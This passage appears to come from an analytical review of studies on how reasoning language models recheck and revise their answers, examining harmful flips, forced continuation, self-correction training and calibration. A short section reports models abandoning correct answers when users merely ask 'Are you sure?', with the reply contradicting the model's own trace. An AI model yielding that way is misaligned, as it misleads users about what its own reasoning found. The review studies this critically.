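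As evidence, the team sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero if the answers are all the same. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 3.0, but accuracy at that point was still 78.3%. For entropy to be that high, the remaining answers would have to be spread over about 1,300 different wrong ones per question if the unit is bits, and even more if it is nats. The measure probably includes differences in wording as well as in the answers, so it isn't good evidence that the answers had scattered.

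They also give three examples in which a model abandons a correct answer, each in a different way. In one, a man buys a house for \$80,000 and spends \$50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The model correctly finds a profit of \$70,000 and confirms it at 5,000 tokens, but ends with −\$10,000 at 12,000 tokens. In another, the model correctly adds 7, 21 and 12 kittens to get 40, but then writes that it has spent enough time and returns to an earlier wrong total of 33.

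In the remaining example, the model simplifies √242. It finds the right answer, 11√2, then starts factoring 242 again. The token limit cuts it off in the middle of the line "242 = 2 \*", and it answers 2. The cutoff caused this error, so rechecking can't explain all the declines in the set-up with exact token counts.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend using the tokens for independent attempts and taking a vote. With 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.1 points, whereas repeated "Waits" lowered it by 11.8. The model could find the right answer to most of these problems by starting again, so the forced rechecks made it abandon answers it could reliably reach.

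### Flip counts that do not add up

*When More Thinking Hurts* appears to document forced flips in the most detail. It covers R1-32B and s1-32B at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, mainly on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. For R1-32B, it reports that harmful flips overtake useful ones at about 7,000 tokens, and that accuracy peaks at 55.8% at 12,000 tokens and falls to 54.9% at 16,000.

The flip counts and the accuracies can't both be right. Between any two budgets, the number of incorrect-to-correct flips minus the number of correct-to-incorrect flips must equal the change in the number of correct answers. The next table applies this check to the paper's counts, with each row covering all flips from that budget up to 16,000 tokens, as the caption describes.

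| Starting budget | Useful flips | Harmful flips | Net change from flips | Net change from accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 142 | 31 | +111 | about +14 |
| 2,000 | 118 | 38 | +80 | +10.3 |
| 4,000 | 87 | 52 | +35 | +5.0 |
| 8,000 | 43 | 61 | −18 | +0.7 |
| 12,000 | 24 | 79 | −55 | −0.5 |

Sixty problems with one answer each can't gain 111 right answers, or even 80. They also can't lose 55 right answers from 12,000 tokens on, since only about 33 were right at that point. The flips from 8,000 tokens on imply that accuracy fell by 30 points, but the reported accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

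The experimenters may have pooled several runs, which would allow larger totals and explain why none of the 14 accuracies in the main AIME table corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 60. But the paper describes deterministic outputs, and pooling can't turn a net loss from 8,000 tokens on into a gain. Reading each row as the flips since the previous budget doesn't help either, because the row for 12,000 tokens would then show a large loss while accuracy rose by two points.

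The evidence for a decline after 12,000 tokens is no stronger. The drop is 0.9 points, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.4, which is less than the 1.7 points that a single problem out of 60 is worth.

A separate analysis without budget forcing has a different problem, which is that its reported accuracy for R1-32B seems too low. It covers 560 traces, one for each of the 60 AIME and 500 MATH-500 problems. The reported accuracies by length average 55.2%, or about 309 right answers. Even if all of those were on MATH-500, R1-32B would have solved only 62% of that benchmark. Muennighoff and colleagues list 94.3% for the distilled R1 they compare with their own 32-billion-parameter model. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with about a twentieth as many parameters, scored 83.2%, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 74.2% even when cut off after 1,000 tokens.

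The printed cases don't match the official problems either. The paper attributes the flip from 220 to 198 described earlier to "AIME 2024 Problem 7", which it calls a combinatorics problem. There are two AIME exams each year. Problem 7 in the 2024 AIME I is an algebra problem with the answer 540, according to the key published by Areteem (2024), a mathematics education organization. Problem 7 in the 2024 AIME II is about divisibility by 7, and its answer is 699. The paper also describes "AIME 2025 Problem 3" as number theory, but Areteem's *2025 AIME I Answer Key Released* (2025) and *2025 AIME II Answer Key Released* (2025) both list problem 3 as combinatorics. These could be numbering mistakes, but readers can't use the examples to check the flips.

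The manual review is affected too. It sampled 80 harmful flips at random from R1-32B's flips on AIME, but according to the table's caption, only 31 occurred at 1,000 tokens or later.

With this many contradictions, neither the crossover at 7,000 tokens nor the review's share of explicit reversals (67.5%) should count as a measurement. The review's three kinds of harmful flip are still plausible, and Ghosal and colleagues give examples of similar failures. The other experiments on weaker models are also consistent with long forced reasoning doing more harm than good, but only those experiments should count as evidence for it.

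### Whether forced rechecks resemble natural ones

The inserted "Wait" may itself suggest an error. In the traces a model has learned from, the word often introduces a doubt, so a model that continues from it may look for something to doubt. In the house-flipping trace, for example, the model twice writes "Wait, I think I'm making a mistake" before recalculating anything, and both times it gets \$70,000 again.

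Muennighoff and colleagues tested several cues on s1-32B, each time blocking the end marker twice:

| Text inserted | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forced continuation | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The model had its largest net loss of right answers when the program blocked the marker and inserted nothing, losing 14 on MATH-500 and five on GPQA Diamond. If the suggestion of an error were the main source of harm, "Wait" should have done more damage than no cue. The results come from one run per condition, so the smaller differences may be noise, but they suggest that making a model continue past its own stopping point can do harm even without a word that expresses doubt.

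Forced rechecks also start from different answers than unprompted ones do. By the time a model tries to stop, it has usually checked its work several times and corrected the mistakes it can find easily, so the remaining errors are ones its own rechecks missed. Qwen3-8B, for example, repaired most of its wrong first answers on MATH-500 unprompted, and a forced recheck would begin only after those repairs. Even a model that rechecks well would therefore be likely to have a low rate of useful flips after an inserted "Wait".

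*When More Thinking Hurts* tries to address this by comparing forced traces with 312 unforced traces that ran past 8,000 tokens, and finds similar accuracy at similar lengths. Even if the figures are reliable, the comparison couldn't settle the question. 78% of the unforced traces came from problems in the top two difficulty levels, so their accuracy would be low whether or not the extra reasoning did harm.

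Zeng and colleagues avoided part of this problem by sampling five solutions to each question and comparing the right ones with the wrong ones. The right solutions were shorter on average for every model and on every set. Because the comparison is within each question, difficulty can't explain that result, but what happened during each attempt can. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same tendency when they sampled from s1-32B until a trace fell under a given length, with looser limits giving lower accuracy. On one question they inspected, the model went straight to the right method under the 4,000-token limit and backtracked a lot under the 8,000-token limit. They suspect that in long traces the model has often gone wrong early, in which case the rechecks are a response to the error and not its cause.

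For the two larger distilled R1 models and LIMO, most of the improvement from forced revision came from solutions that were initially short. The model has probably checked a short solution less, so another check is more likely to find an error it would have caught on its own. A model's behavior on its fortieth consecutive recheck is weak evidence of what it does when it can stop.

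## A second pass over a finished answer

A second pass starts after the model has given its final answer, whereas forced continuation interrupts a model that was about to stop. Researchers score the answers before and after the review. They call the process intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside help, such as a search engine, the output of a test program, or feedback that its first answer was wrong. In many versions, the model critiques its answer and then answers again with the critique in its context.

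This set-up is older than reasoning models, but the early arguments about it still apply to them.

### Gains that came from the answer key

By 2023, researchers had reported that several methods improved models' answers by having the models review them, with gains of about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonsenseQA. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced these gains to the stopping rule. After each round, the experimenters had compared the answer with the answer key and stopped if it was right. Only wrong answers went back for review, so the review could not turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.

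When an answer key limits revision to wrong answers, even random guessing looks like self-correction. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so four remain after a wrong first answer, and two different guesses will include the right one half the time. Huang and colleagues calculated that such guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers. GPT-4 would have reached 91.0% by guessing but reached only 85.5% by reviewing.

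They then removed the key and had the models review every answer, right or wrong. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
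| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2, CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. It changed its answer on the other 334 or so, but ended with only about 16 fewer right answers. The remaining changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or were corrections and new errors that offset each other, which is roughly what would happen if the model answered some of the problems afresh.

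On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, so it must have abandoned at least about half of its correct answers. Sampling a new answer would have left accuracy unchanged on average, so the review itself did harm. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, and that the request to review pushes the model to pick another one. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some.

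More neutral wording didn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues tried three review requests on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2, including one that said the answer could be correct or incorrect, and none raised accuracy on either test. When asked to verify its answer and explain, Llama-2 scored 24.0% on CommonsenseQA, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

Other reported gains came from a vague first instruction. In one writing task, the model had to use all of 20 to 30 given words, but the original instruction didn't make that clear. The model then identified the missing words when it reviewed its answer. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, the first attempt included 81.8% of the words, and the reviewed version included 75.1%.

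A survey from the following year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), likewise found that unfair set-ups had made several earlier results look too favorable. It also found that review works best when a model can verify each part of an answer separately.

A review should also be compared with simpler uses of the same computing time. One round of review takes three calls to the model. Using three calls to get independent answers to each GSM8K problem, then taking the most common one, raised the accuracy of an earlier version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%.

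On *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models answering without extended reasoning reviewed their answers and changed 342 from correct to incorrect and 233 from incorrect to correct. According to the paper, the main cause of 69.6% of the harmful flips was a critique that found a problem where there was none. The net loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as one would expect when models have more correct answers to lose on easy questions.

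### Training a model to review

Models that don't review their answers well by default might learn to. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two of Google's Gemini models on pairs of attempts at the same problem. Before and after training, they measured the share of all problems where the answer flipped from correct to incorrect, and the share where it flipped from incorrect to correct. MATH here means 500 held-out problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

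| Model and test | First answer right | Second answer right | Useful flips | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, before | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, after | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval, before | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval, after | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, the net effect of the review improved by 15.6 points, and 14.4 of those came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model kept 98% of its right answers, up from 70%, but fixed only 14.5% of its wrong ones, up from about 10%. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers.

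The starting point on MATH was unusually bad, perhaps partly because the model was told that there "might be an error in the solution above". With the prompts from Self-Refine, an older method, the untrained model lost only one point, as 3.2% of answers changed from wrong to right and 4.2% from right to wrong.

A model can avoid harmful flips by never changing its answers. Kumar and colleagues first tried fine-tuning on examples of repaired errors, and in one version they added examples in which both the first and second answers were correct. The resulting model had no flips in either direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts led to the same behavior, because a model can earn the full reward by answering well the first time and repeating that answer.

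Their method, SCoRe, works against this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer, while holding the first close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, two right answers score 2, a repair scores 3, two wrong answers score 0 and a harmful flip scores $-1$. Because a repair gets a higher reward than two right answers, the bonus could in principle encourage wrong first answers. The results show no sign of this, as first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

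If the trained model were simply redrawing its answers on MATH, a split as uneven as its 29 useful and 7 harmful flips would occur less than once in a thousand tries. But the practical gain is smaller than the table suggests. A model that the team trained only to answer once reached 61.8% on its first attempt. The model trained to review finished 2.6 points higher, but it wrote two responses instead of one. The model trained to answer once also lost 2.4 points when it reviewed its work. This loss is relevant to reasoning models because their training also usually rewards a single final answer.

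The method may not suit small models. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that this kind of training collapsed when applied to them. When Qwen2.5-1.5B's second response was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the training had little real revision to reward.

### Reasoning models reviewing their own answers

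Like a forced recheck, a second pass over a reasoning model's answer can correct only the errors that the model's own rechecks missed. Two results suggest that this leaves little to gain. Phi-4-reasoning-plus changed about as many GSM8K answers from correct to incorrect as from incorrect to correct, and the AIME answers in Wu's experiment hardly changed.

In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four established ways of asking a model to review its answer, using o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and R1. The simplest is to ask the model to refine its answer. In Self-Refine and Reflexion, the model writes feedback first. In Self-Tick, it writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions and acts on any that its answer fails. The next table combines results for the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with counts calculated from the published percentages. Before review, o3-mini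 had 46 right answers and R1 had 43.

| Review method | o3-mini, useful | o3-mini, harmful | R1, useful | R1, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple refinement | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Self-Tick | 4 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Reflexion | 2 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Self-Thought | 4 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

With simple refinement and Self-Refine, both models changed correct answers to incorrect ones about as often as the reverse. With the other two established methods, R1 changed a quarter of its correct answers to incorrect ones and fixed very few wrong ones. A second pass over the same first answers can therefore leave a model's accuracy about the same or lower it, depending on the request.

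Self-Thought, the method Wan and colleagues propose, did best. The model writes a general template of the task, listing its variables and constraints, and then solves the problem again using the template, the question and the old answer. This is more like a better-prepared second attempt than a check of the first answer, so the gains are weak evidence of error detection. They are also small, at four extra right answers for o3-mini and three for R1.

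I would be careful with the largest losses in this work.

On the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, o3-mini got 85 of 98 problems right at first and none after reviewing with Self-Tick. Reconsidering the answers is unlikely to have made all 85 wrong, so the more likely cause is that the review changed the output format and the grader could no longer parse it. The same fault may account for some of R1's losses on this game, where it lost between 25 and 68 right answers across the four established methods.

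### Answers that are easy to check

Harmful flips in the Game of 24 are puzzling because anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on another task with easily checked answers, SAT, in which the model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values can be very hard to find, but checking them only takes substituting them into the formula. The researchers compared SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an expert-level test. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of all four outcomes.

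| Model | SAT, right answers lost | SAT, wrong answers fixed | HLE, right answers lost | HLE, wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 68% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 58% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 100% | 27% | 16% |

The losses on HLE are less alarming than they look because the first four models got only 9.5% to 16.5% of the questions right at first, and many of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Accuracy still rose slightly in every model because there were so many wrong answers to fix. Gemini Pro, which reasons before it answers, made 17 useful and 15 harmful flips on HLE. We would expect similar numbers if it had simply redrawn some of its answers.

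On SAT, a redraw can't explain the results, because Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed nearly three quarters of its errors without losing a right answer. This is strong evidence that a model can detect errors when a mechanical test for them exists. The comparison with HLE is flawed, though, because the model revised its SAT answers directly but had to write a critique first on HLE, and a request for criticism may itself lead to more changes. Stav and colleagues correctly point out that their before-and-after comparisons hold the procedure fixed within each task, but the extra step could still account for part of the difference in harmful flips between tasks.

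They also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each kind of task in BBEH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, for how easily a model could verify an answer. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from review. On tasks that scored low on both verifiability and the amount of reasoning required, such as recommending a film, review helped little or made results worse.

### Re-reading a trace to judge confidence

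A review can reassess confidence in an answer without changing the answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models to answer a question and state their confidence, then gave them back their reasoning traces and asked for a new confidence estimate. They didn't allow the models to change their answers, partly because models that are unsure tend to switch back and forth between options.

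A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In one study, reasoning models were typically overconfident, often giving wrong answers with more than 85% confidence, and longer reasoning made this worse. Having the models reread their reasoning with a more critical prompt improved calibration for o3-mini and R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example, a model dated a 1969 artwork to 1961 with 75% confidence. When it reread its reasoning, it noted that the date rested on biographical guesswork and lowered its confidence to 20%.

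A second pass can improve a model's calibration without helping it find errors. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer. If a request to look for flaws lowers every estimate to 60%, calibration becomes perfect, but the estimates still don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Confidence would have to fall further for wrong answers than for right ones to show that re-reading detects errors.

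### Tasks without a single right answer

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) used a task with no answer key. They asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of trick questions. The best-known item says that a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1.00 more than the ball, then asks what the ball costs. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. A valid new item needs a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and must not copy a published item.

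Of the 256 first attempts, 59 (23%) were valid. The models then explained why each invalid item had failed, wrote themselves advice, and tried again. The share of valid items rose to 44%, averaged over four ways of retrying. However, in 97 of 120 classified failures (81%), the new attempt failed in the same way as the old one. Reasoning models had no advantage over other models.

As in the early experiments with an answer key, the models retried only items that had already failed, so accuracy could not fall. The results should therefore be compared with those expected from a new attempt without reflection. If every retry had the same 23% chance of success as a first attempt, about 41% of items would have been valid, close to the observed 44%. For items that the models had to invent, the expected share was 31% and the observed share was 28%. For existing trick questions that they only had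 to find and adapt, the expected share was about 49% and the observed share was about 60%, so reflection may have helped there.

The repeated failures are harder to interpret because unrelated failures can match by chance. If 90% of failures were of one kind, for example, two unrelated failures would match 82% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues therefore made a comparison with random draws, and they conclude that the gains came largely from producing a valid item by chance. Three language models did the grading, and they agreed only moderately with human graders.

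### Review and social pressure

In everyday use, a model often reviews its answer because a user objects. A neutral request for review leaves open whether the answer is right, while social pressure gives the model a reason to change it that is unrelated to the problem, such as another person's doubt, an appeal to experts or a suggested wrong answer. The distinction isn't sharp, because "Are you sure?" can be either, and asking a model to find problems in a correct answer already applies some pressure.

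Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models eight times in a row without new evidence. When Qwen3-32B first abandoned a right answer, its trace still reached the right conclusion in about half of the cases on two multiple-choice sets (67 and 40 flips) and in a third of the 25 cases on GSM8K. In one example, the user asked only "Are you sure?", and the trace worked through the options again and settled on C, but the reply gave D. GPT-4o, the second model to read the traces, agreed on 86 of 100 such cases, although both models saw at most 6,000 characters of each trace and could have missed a later change in its conclusion. These flips are weak evidence about self-checking, because the recheck in the trace was right and the error appeared only in the reply. Where the trace changed along with the answer, the user's insistence could have been the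 cause, so those flips don't show how the model would have judged its answer if left alone either.

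## What sets off a recheck, and which rechecks end badly

A user's objection can prompt a model to recheck its answer, but when nobody objects, the prompt has to come from the question or the model's own text. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that it often comes from a quick guess. On this account, the model guesses the answer as soon as it reads the question, then rechecks when working the problem out gives a different result.

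### A quick guess that disagrees with the working

The guess, which Dang and colleagues call an "internal bias", rarely appears in the trace. To extract it, they made the model answer without reasoning, 64 times per question with varied wording. They then measured the deviation, which is the guess's distance from the answer at the end of a normal trace. For numerical answers, they averaged the absolute difference between each direct answer and the final one. For multiple choice, they took the share of direct answers that differed from the final one.

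The main results cover R1, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on three sets of questions: counting how often a letter occurs in a word (asked in Chinese), logic puzzles from KnowLogic, and AIME 2024. In all nine combinations of model and question set, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions with the larger deviation. In one example, R1 is asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". It guesses 2, correctly counts 3, and then writes far more text rechecking the answer than it did counting.

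Dang and colleagues found that traces in the same task took about equally long to reach their first answer, whatever the deviation, which is evidence that a large deviation does not just mean the question is hard. This is fairly convincing for letter counting but less so for AIME, where the size of the correct answer affects the deviation. If a model guesses about 20 on every problem, the deviation is large when the answer is 900 and small when it is 25, even if both guesses are equally uninformed.

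Disagreement with a direct guess can be a very poor sign that the final answer is wrong. R1's most common direct answer was right on 55.8% of the letter-counting questions, and its final answer was right on 99.2%. So on at least 43.4% of all the questions, the two disagreed and the final answer was right, while they disagreed and the final answer was wrong on at most 0.8%. The final answer was therefore right in at least 98% of the disagreements. On AIME 2024, the direct answers were right at most 3.3% of the time, so they conflict with nearly every final answer, right or wrong.

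Dang and colleagues ran two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to test whether the guess causes the extra reflection. In the first, they deleted the question from the model's context as soon as the trace contained an answer. This left the model's reasoning in the context but prevented it from using the question to form the same guess again.

| Questions | Accuracy, question kept | Accuracy, question removed | Reduction in text after the first answer |
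|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 93.8% | 93.2% | 31.1% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 73.4% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| KnowLogic | 27.2% | 29.3% | 33.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 34.3% |

The AIME gains are one problem out of 30 in 2024 and three in 2025. Dang and colleagues attribute the improvements on the harder sets largely to traces that previously repeated themselves until they hit the length limit and now finish. The gains therefore provide little evidence about harmful flips.

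Removing the question shortened the traces more where the guess was further off. If both halves of the Chinese letter-counting questions reached their first answer at about the same point, the high-deviation half lost about 40% of the text after that point and the low-deviation half about 30%. The same calculation for AIME 2024 gives 59% and 42%, with only 15 problems in each half. A simpler explanation for the shorter traces is that a model that can't see the question can't reread it to check whether it misunderstood something, which should discourage checking of any kind. But a general loss of the ability to check would not obviously produce the difference between the halves.

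In the second experiment, Dang and colleagues changed the guess itself by fine-tuning the model. They trained one copy on false statements of the answers to the 500 letter-counting questions with the smallest deviation, with each statement reworded 50 ways. They trained another copy on true statements of the answers to the 500 questions with the largest deviation. For comparison, they trained other copies on false or true statements about other words.

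| Questions tested | Statements used in training | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest deviation | False, about other words | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Smallest deviation | False, about these words | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Largest deviation | True, about other words | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Largest deviation | True, about these words | 412.1 | 76.6% |

A false belief about the answer made traces 28% longer, and a true one made them 31% shorter. This is good evidence that what the model "remembers" about an answer affects how much it writes, at least on one simple task. The 6.1-point loss in accuracy is more relevant to harmful flips, but its cause is unclear. The model may have counted correctly and then switched to the answer in its false memory, or the false memory may have made the first count wrong. Dang and colleagues report no intermediate answers that would distinguish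 these two explanations.

They also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. At the start of a reflection, attention to the question was more than four times its level elsewhere in the trace. They suggest that this revives the guess. But we would expect the same pattern from a model that rereads the question to check its work, so this finding adds little to the evidence from the two experiments.

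Four existing methods for shortening traces all reduced their length on letter counting, but high-deviation traces were still 27% to 46% longer than low-deviation ones, compared with 31.5% before. With one method, fine-tuning on short solutions, the model also lost four of its 19 right answers on AIME 2024.

*Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces the same problem to self-doubt after correct answers, according to Lee and colleagues. A wrong guess about whether an answer is correct could produce this doubt. But the doubt doesn't show that rechecking fails to detect errors, because a model that doubts every answer and one that mostly doubts wrong answers would both doubt some correct ones.

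### Which words go with wrong answers

If some kinds of rechecking tend to end badly, wrong traces might contain different language from right ones. Lee and colleagues compared the two in 960 traces from Nemotron-4B, a small NVIDIA reasoning model that attempted each of 30 AIME problems 32 times. (They give the AIME year as 2025 in the text but 2024 in the captions.) They sorted the traces into five equal groups by length and searched them for preset phrases and repeated numbers.

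Hesitation markers such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" appeared about once every 200 words in both right and wrong traces, so their frequency doesn't help predict which traces end badly, at least for this model.

Recomputation differed much more between wrong and right traces. In every group except the longest, wrong traces had 1.5 to 3 times as many recomputations per 100 words as right ones. The figures were 14.6 for wrong traces and 4.9 for right ones in the shortest group, and 9.9 and 5.2 in the next.

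Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model repeatedly reopening results it has already established, but their search is too crude to show that. It counts any number that appears at least three times near an equals, plus, minus or multiplication sign. The 2 in an equation that begins with 2*x* would qualify if the model copied the equation from line to line without recalculating anything. A density of 14.6 also means one "recomputation" every seven words, which must include a lot of ordinary algebra. The difference may partly reflect how the model tries to solve the problem. A model that can't find a neat solution may try one number after another, and such attempts repeat many numbers and are likely to fail.

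Counts per trace are harder to interpret than densities. Lee and colleagues call abandonment (phrases such as "dead end" or "let me try another") the strongest single predictor of failure and report that it is 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces. Elsewhere, they give the same ratio for the word "alternatively" alone. But wrong traces are also much longer. If a phrase appeared once every 2,000 words in all traces, a right trace of 4,000 words would contain it twice and a wrong one of 16,000 words eight times. The ratio would be four, even though the model gave up equally often per word in both.

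Lee and colleagues found that, on hard problems, Nemotron-4B's responses used either fewer than 2,000 tokens, with 88% accuracy, or between 10,000 and 25,000, with 0.6% accuracy. The longer responses are at least five times as long as the shorter ones, so length alone could produce a fourfold difference in abandonment.

They also distinguish general doubt from a stated contradiction, such as "that's not possible". In one AIME 2025 problem about two touching circles, the model they trained gets a distance of 24 where the question gives 6 and writes that this is impossible. It then corrects its picture of how the circles touch and reaches the right answer, 293. A model with standard training tries eight sets of values and runs out of tokens. In the first trace, the recheck starts from a specific conflict that shows what has to change.

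The averages support the distinction less well than the example does. Lee and colleagues compared models trained with and without their method, which rewards stretches of reasoning that lead to right answers. With it, abandonment fell by 41% and hesitation by 14%, while contradictions rose by 13% and average accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.4%. By their own figures, contradictions and accuracy rose together on only two of the four test sets, though they report three. On AIME 2025, contradictions rose and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Accuracy rose most, by 4.1 points, on the one set where contradictions became rarer.

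### Changes of approach in small models

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for a rarer event, which they call a reasoning shift. A trace counts only if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and then makes a material revision, by switching methods, replacing a candidate answer or resolving a contradiction. This is mostly what this reference calls a change of approach, with some flips mixed in. Rechecks that confirm the earlier result don't count.

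They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning, separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a grid to free one car. Every 50 training steps, they saved a copy of the model and sampled eight responses per question at each of four temperatures. They also tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on MATH-500 only, which brought the total to 1,043,200 traces. A program searched the traces for the phrases, and GPT-4o judged whether a real revision followed. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 examples, although the annotators often disagreed with each other.

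About 6.3% of all traces contained a shift. The next table breaks this down and adds two outside models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested without further training.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
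| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| R1, MATH-500 | 4.96% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

The overall rate depends heavily on Rush Hour, which accounts for about 70% of the shifts in the million traces. Without it, the rate is about 2.8%. Rush Hour also distorts the main comparison for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which traces with shifts were right 2.57% of the time and traces without them 16.44%. The model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle with or without a shift, so including those failures lowers the accuracy of traces with shifts much more than that of traces without them.

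These traces are also shorter than those in most research on rechecking. The mathematics prompt limits the model to 750 tokens, whereas in Kang and colleagues' test R1-0528 wrote thousands of tokens on such problems and got 95.2% of its first answers right. R1's accuracy here was near 54%, which suggests that the token limit or the strict matching of answers lowered its score. The main text and the appendix also give different rates for R1's shifts on MATH-500, with at most 0.25% of traces in one and about 5% in the other.

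The shifts were also not entirely spontaneous. The crossword prompt includes an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check fails, and the other two prompts include instructions to repeat the reasoning if the model finds an error.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then applied a stricter definition, for a true "aha moment". All earlier copies of the model must have mostly failed on the problem and rarely shifted, and in the current copy, traces with a shift must be right more often than traces overall. Very few cases qualified. Even with lenient thresholds at the highest temperature, only 0.57% of the combinations of a MATH-500 problem and a saved model did.

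With eight traces per combination, a single lucky response can satisfy the last condition. In one printed example, one of the eight traces contained a shift, and it was the only one marked right. The correct answer, the smallest possible sum of the absolute values of four coefficients, is 27, but the trace's printed answer is −1/27. A sum of absolute values can't be negative, so this "aha moment" seems to be a marking error.

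### Separating hard problems from harmful rechecks

On MATH-500, every model did worse in traces with shifts. But hard problems tend to cause both doubt and errors, so this doesn't show that shifts cause wrong answers.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 easy problems with 90% accuracy and 1,000 hard ones with 30% accuracy. It changes approach in 5% of the easy attempts and 25% of the hard ones, and this never alters the result.

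| | With a change of approach | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Easy attempts | 45 right of 50 | 855 right of 950 |
| Hard attempts | 75 right of 250 | 225 right of 750 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **40.0%** | **63.5%** |

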